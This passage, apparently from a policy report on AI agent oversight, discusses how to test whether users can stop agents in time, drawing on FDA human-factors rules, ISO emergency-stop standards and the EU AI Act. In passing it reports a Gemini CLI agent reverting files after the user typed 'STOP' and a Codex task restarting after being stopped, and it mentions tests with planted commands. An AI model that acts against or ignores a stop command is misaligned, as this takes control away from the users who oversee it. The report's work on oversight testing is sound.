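A small group proves little even if everyone in it succeeds. If nine screen reader users all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. Ruling out a 5% failure rate in each of four groups takes 59 people per group, or 236 in total, with no failures. Under that rule, an interface that fails 1% of each group would pass all four tests only about 9% of the time. Testing larger groups and allowing a few failures would reject fewer good designs, but recruiting even 59 people who use switches may be impractical. In that case the team can publish that group's size and the failure rate it could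 not rule out, without merging the group into a total that looks more reassuring.

### The medical-device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long recommended validation tests with users for devices such as infusion pumps. It revised its main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. Its core expectations are the same as in the 2016 edition, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

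Under the 2016 edition of FDA's guidance, the manufacturer identifies and tests every task in which a use error could cause serious harm, however rare the task is. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group and lists sensory and physical impairments among the differences to consider. Participants should receive about the same training as real users, and the company's own employees should almost never take part. Apple's study of simulated agents would not qualify as validation because it recruited only employees.

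The facilitator records every use error and every "close call", in which a participant recovers before harm occurs, and asks about each one afterwards. In the guidance's hypothetical example, three participants begin purging an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the display confused them and two others, so the manufacturer redesigns the display and tests it again. FDA does not accept a promise to fix a dangerous flaw in the next version, or "additional training" without evidence that the training works.

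Unlike the criterion for the inbox agent, the guidance sets no pass rate. It describes validation as "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Its minimum of 15 participants rests on a 2003 software study in which samples of that size found 97% of the known problems on average. The study measured how many problems a sample finds, not how often users fail, and even if all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could still be 18%. A team testing an agent needs both interviews and statistics, because interviews can explain the one failure among 93 participants, while statistics can estimate an upper limit on how common such failures are.

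### The emergency-stop model

Machinery standards set requirements for the stop control itself. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the control must be easy to reach and available at all times, and its command must override the machine's other functions. The control must stay engaged until someone resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. A manufacturer can check these properties by inspecting and operating the machine, without recruiting participants.

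Most of these rules carry over to agents. A stop control can stay in one place, override queued messages and helper agents, and keep the task stopped until the user deliberately restarts it. The Codex task that restarted with the user's next message would fail the last of these requirements. The standard also treats an emergency stop as a backup to other protective measures, which suits agents that can do harm before anyone reacts.

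However, halting software can leave work half done, whereas a saw is usually safest without power. Suppose an agent is replacing a supplier's bank details in an address book and a payment schedule. If it stops after changing only the address book, the next payment may go to the old account. Another machinery standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes an emergency stop that cuts power immediately from one that first brings the machine to a controlled halt. A controlled stop for the agent would finish the second change or undo the first, then cut off the agent's access.

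Ordinary software should carry out that controlled stop. If the model does the cleanup, it might take another harmful action, as Gemini CLI did when it reverted files after its user typed "STOP". The tester can interrupt the agent at each point in a multi-part change and compare the result with a list of acceptable states. Any time the agent spends reaching a safe state counts towards its stop latency.

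### What EU law asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's main oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output, override or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The system must also help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

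An agent that tidies a private inbox would not normally be high-risk. In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the law firm SRD interprets the European Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a general-purpose agent could be high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements.

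Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union postponed it in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

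Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards. The amendments also leave AI in machinery mainly to the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements.

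### Providing a control and showing that people can use it

Article 14 of the Act requires a result, that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but does not mention user tests. Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems meet the requirements, using metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but does not explicitly require users to take part. One provider might therefore rely on a working button and a training course, while a regulator might ask for evidence that the trained people stop the system in time. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

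Technical standards may narrow the disagreement. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. Its table of contents includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. Public comments closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. If the EU formally recognises the final standard, providers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the wording of these clauses could largely determine how much user testing they do. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed drafts like this to skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well.

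A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a form of seeded error, called a "forced error mode", to test whether the people using a system trust it too much.

Accessibility law has a similar gap between the control and its use.

| Law | Main coverage | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Listed consumer products and services, including phones, online shops and banking, since June 2025 | Accessible design and information on how the product or service meets the requirements |
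| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public bodies' websites and apps | Accessible design and a published accessibility statement |
| US Section 508 | Technology that federal agencies buy, develop or use | Technical criteria that include WCAG 2.0, levels A and AA |
| 2024 rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act | State and local governments' websites and apps | WCAG 2.1, levels A and AA |

The AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to comply with both EU accessibility laws. An agent built into a banking app would probably count as part of a covered service, but it is less clear whether a stand-alone agent would be covered. The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers many private businesses, but its regulations set no technical standard for those businesses' websites. None of these laws requires a company to show that a sample of disabled people can stop an agent in time.

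### What developers, benchmarks and indexes record

Among the studies described here, Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is the closest a developer has come to publishing such a test, but it tested approval prompts, not a stop control. The Google and OpenAI help pages describe how their controls should work but give no results from user tests.

Agent safety benchmarks don't show whether an interface passes. Wang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks fix the user's role and score the model's behaviour. They don't vary what the user knows, when the user can stop the agent or whether the user can undo its work. Incident databases also inconsistently record how the person and agent interacted.

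The 2025 AI Agent Index, a public survey of 30 agents, relies on published information and correspondence with developers, so it can record that a company documents a stop control but can't establish how many people would find it. A developer could fill that gap by publishing the product version, the fault, the time limit, and the number of participants and failures in each user group.

### Should user testing be mandatory?

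The case for a legal requirement is that checklists can miss whether people are able to use a control in practice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give "There is a stop button" as the start of a possible checklist item. A provider can tick it even if nobody uses the button in time. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, providers could present almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact. Testing with users against a criterion set in advance makes that harder.

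Cost is a serious objection. Langer and colleagues note that user studies need specialist skills and that uncertainty about compliance could burden small businesses most. At $100 an hour, the rate Peng and colleagues paid blind and low-vision participants, one-hour sessions with 236 people would cost $23,600 in participant pay alone. A large developer can afford that, as Anthropic's much larger study shows. For small companies, the law could require tests only for agents that can cause serious or irreversible harm, or accept shared results for a standard stop control used in many products, though those results would not cover how each product's agent responds to the stop command.

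Products also change quickly, so a result may be out of date within weeks. But most updates affect only part of the interface, and a company can retest only that part. Having to retest the stop control after every change gives a developer that changes it monthly a reason to keep it stable, as machinery makers do.

The hardest objection to answer is that test tasks are artificial and companies might design their products to pass them. A failure is still useful evidence, because if attentive participants can't find a button when asked to, distracted users are unlikely to do better. A pass is weaker evidence, and the FDA recommends testing under actual conditions of use when a simulation can't reproduce them.

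Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with user tests, using the tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. For agents, possible harm is a better reason to require user tests than an unclear checklist result, because an interface can clearly pass every item and still not work for its users. The case for mandatory testing is strongest for agents that move money, delete data or act on other people's affairs, and weak for an agent that only gathers hotel prices.

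### When to test again

A pass applies to the combination of model, interface and settings that was tested. Wang and colleagues found that the same model can fail differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. Removing approval prompts by default may therefore affect the result as much as changing the model.

Evaluators could limit retesting by following medical-device practice. FDA advises manufacturers that modify a device to analyse which user interactions the change affects, directly or indirectly, and allows them to test only those. Under guidance issued in May 2026, a manufacturer can sometimes explain why it needs no new test, but must include objective evidence that its existing safeguards still work, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*.

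| Change to the agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, same interface | Automated stop tests, and a check for new kinds of fault and changes in speed or in the wording of the trace |
| Stop control moved or renamed | Findability test with new participants, and the accessibility audit |
| Fewer or differently worded approval prompts | Long approval session with planted requests |
| Access to a new tool, such as payments | Risk analysis, then user tests of any new critical tasks |
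| Screen reader or browser update | Live audit with the affected software |

A faster model can invalidate a pass even if nothing on the screen changes. Suppose the old agent had an intervention window of 20 seconds, and all 59 participants stopped it within 18. If the new model shortens the window to 10 seconds, the team can compare the recorded times with the new limit before recruiting anyone. If 30 of the 59 participants took longer than 10 seconds, the old result no longer supports a pass, and the team has to slow the agent down or redesign the interface before testing it again.
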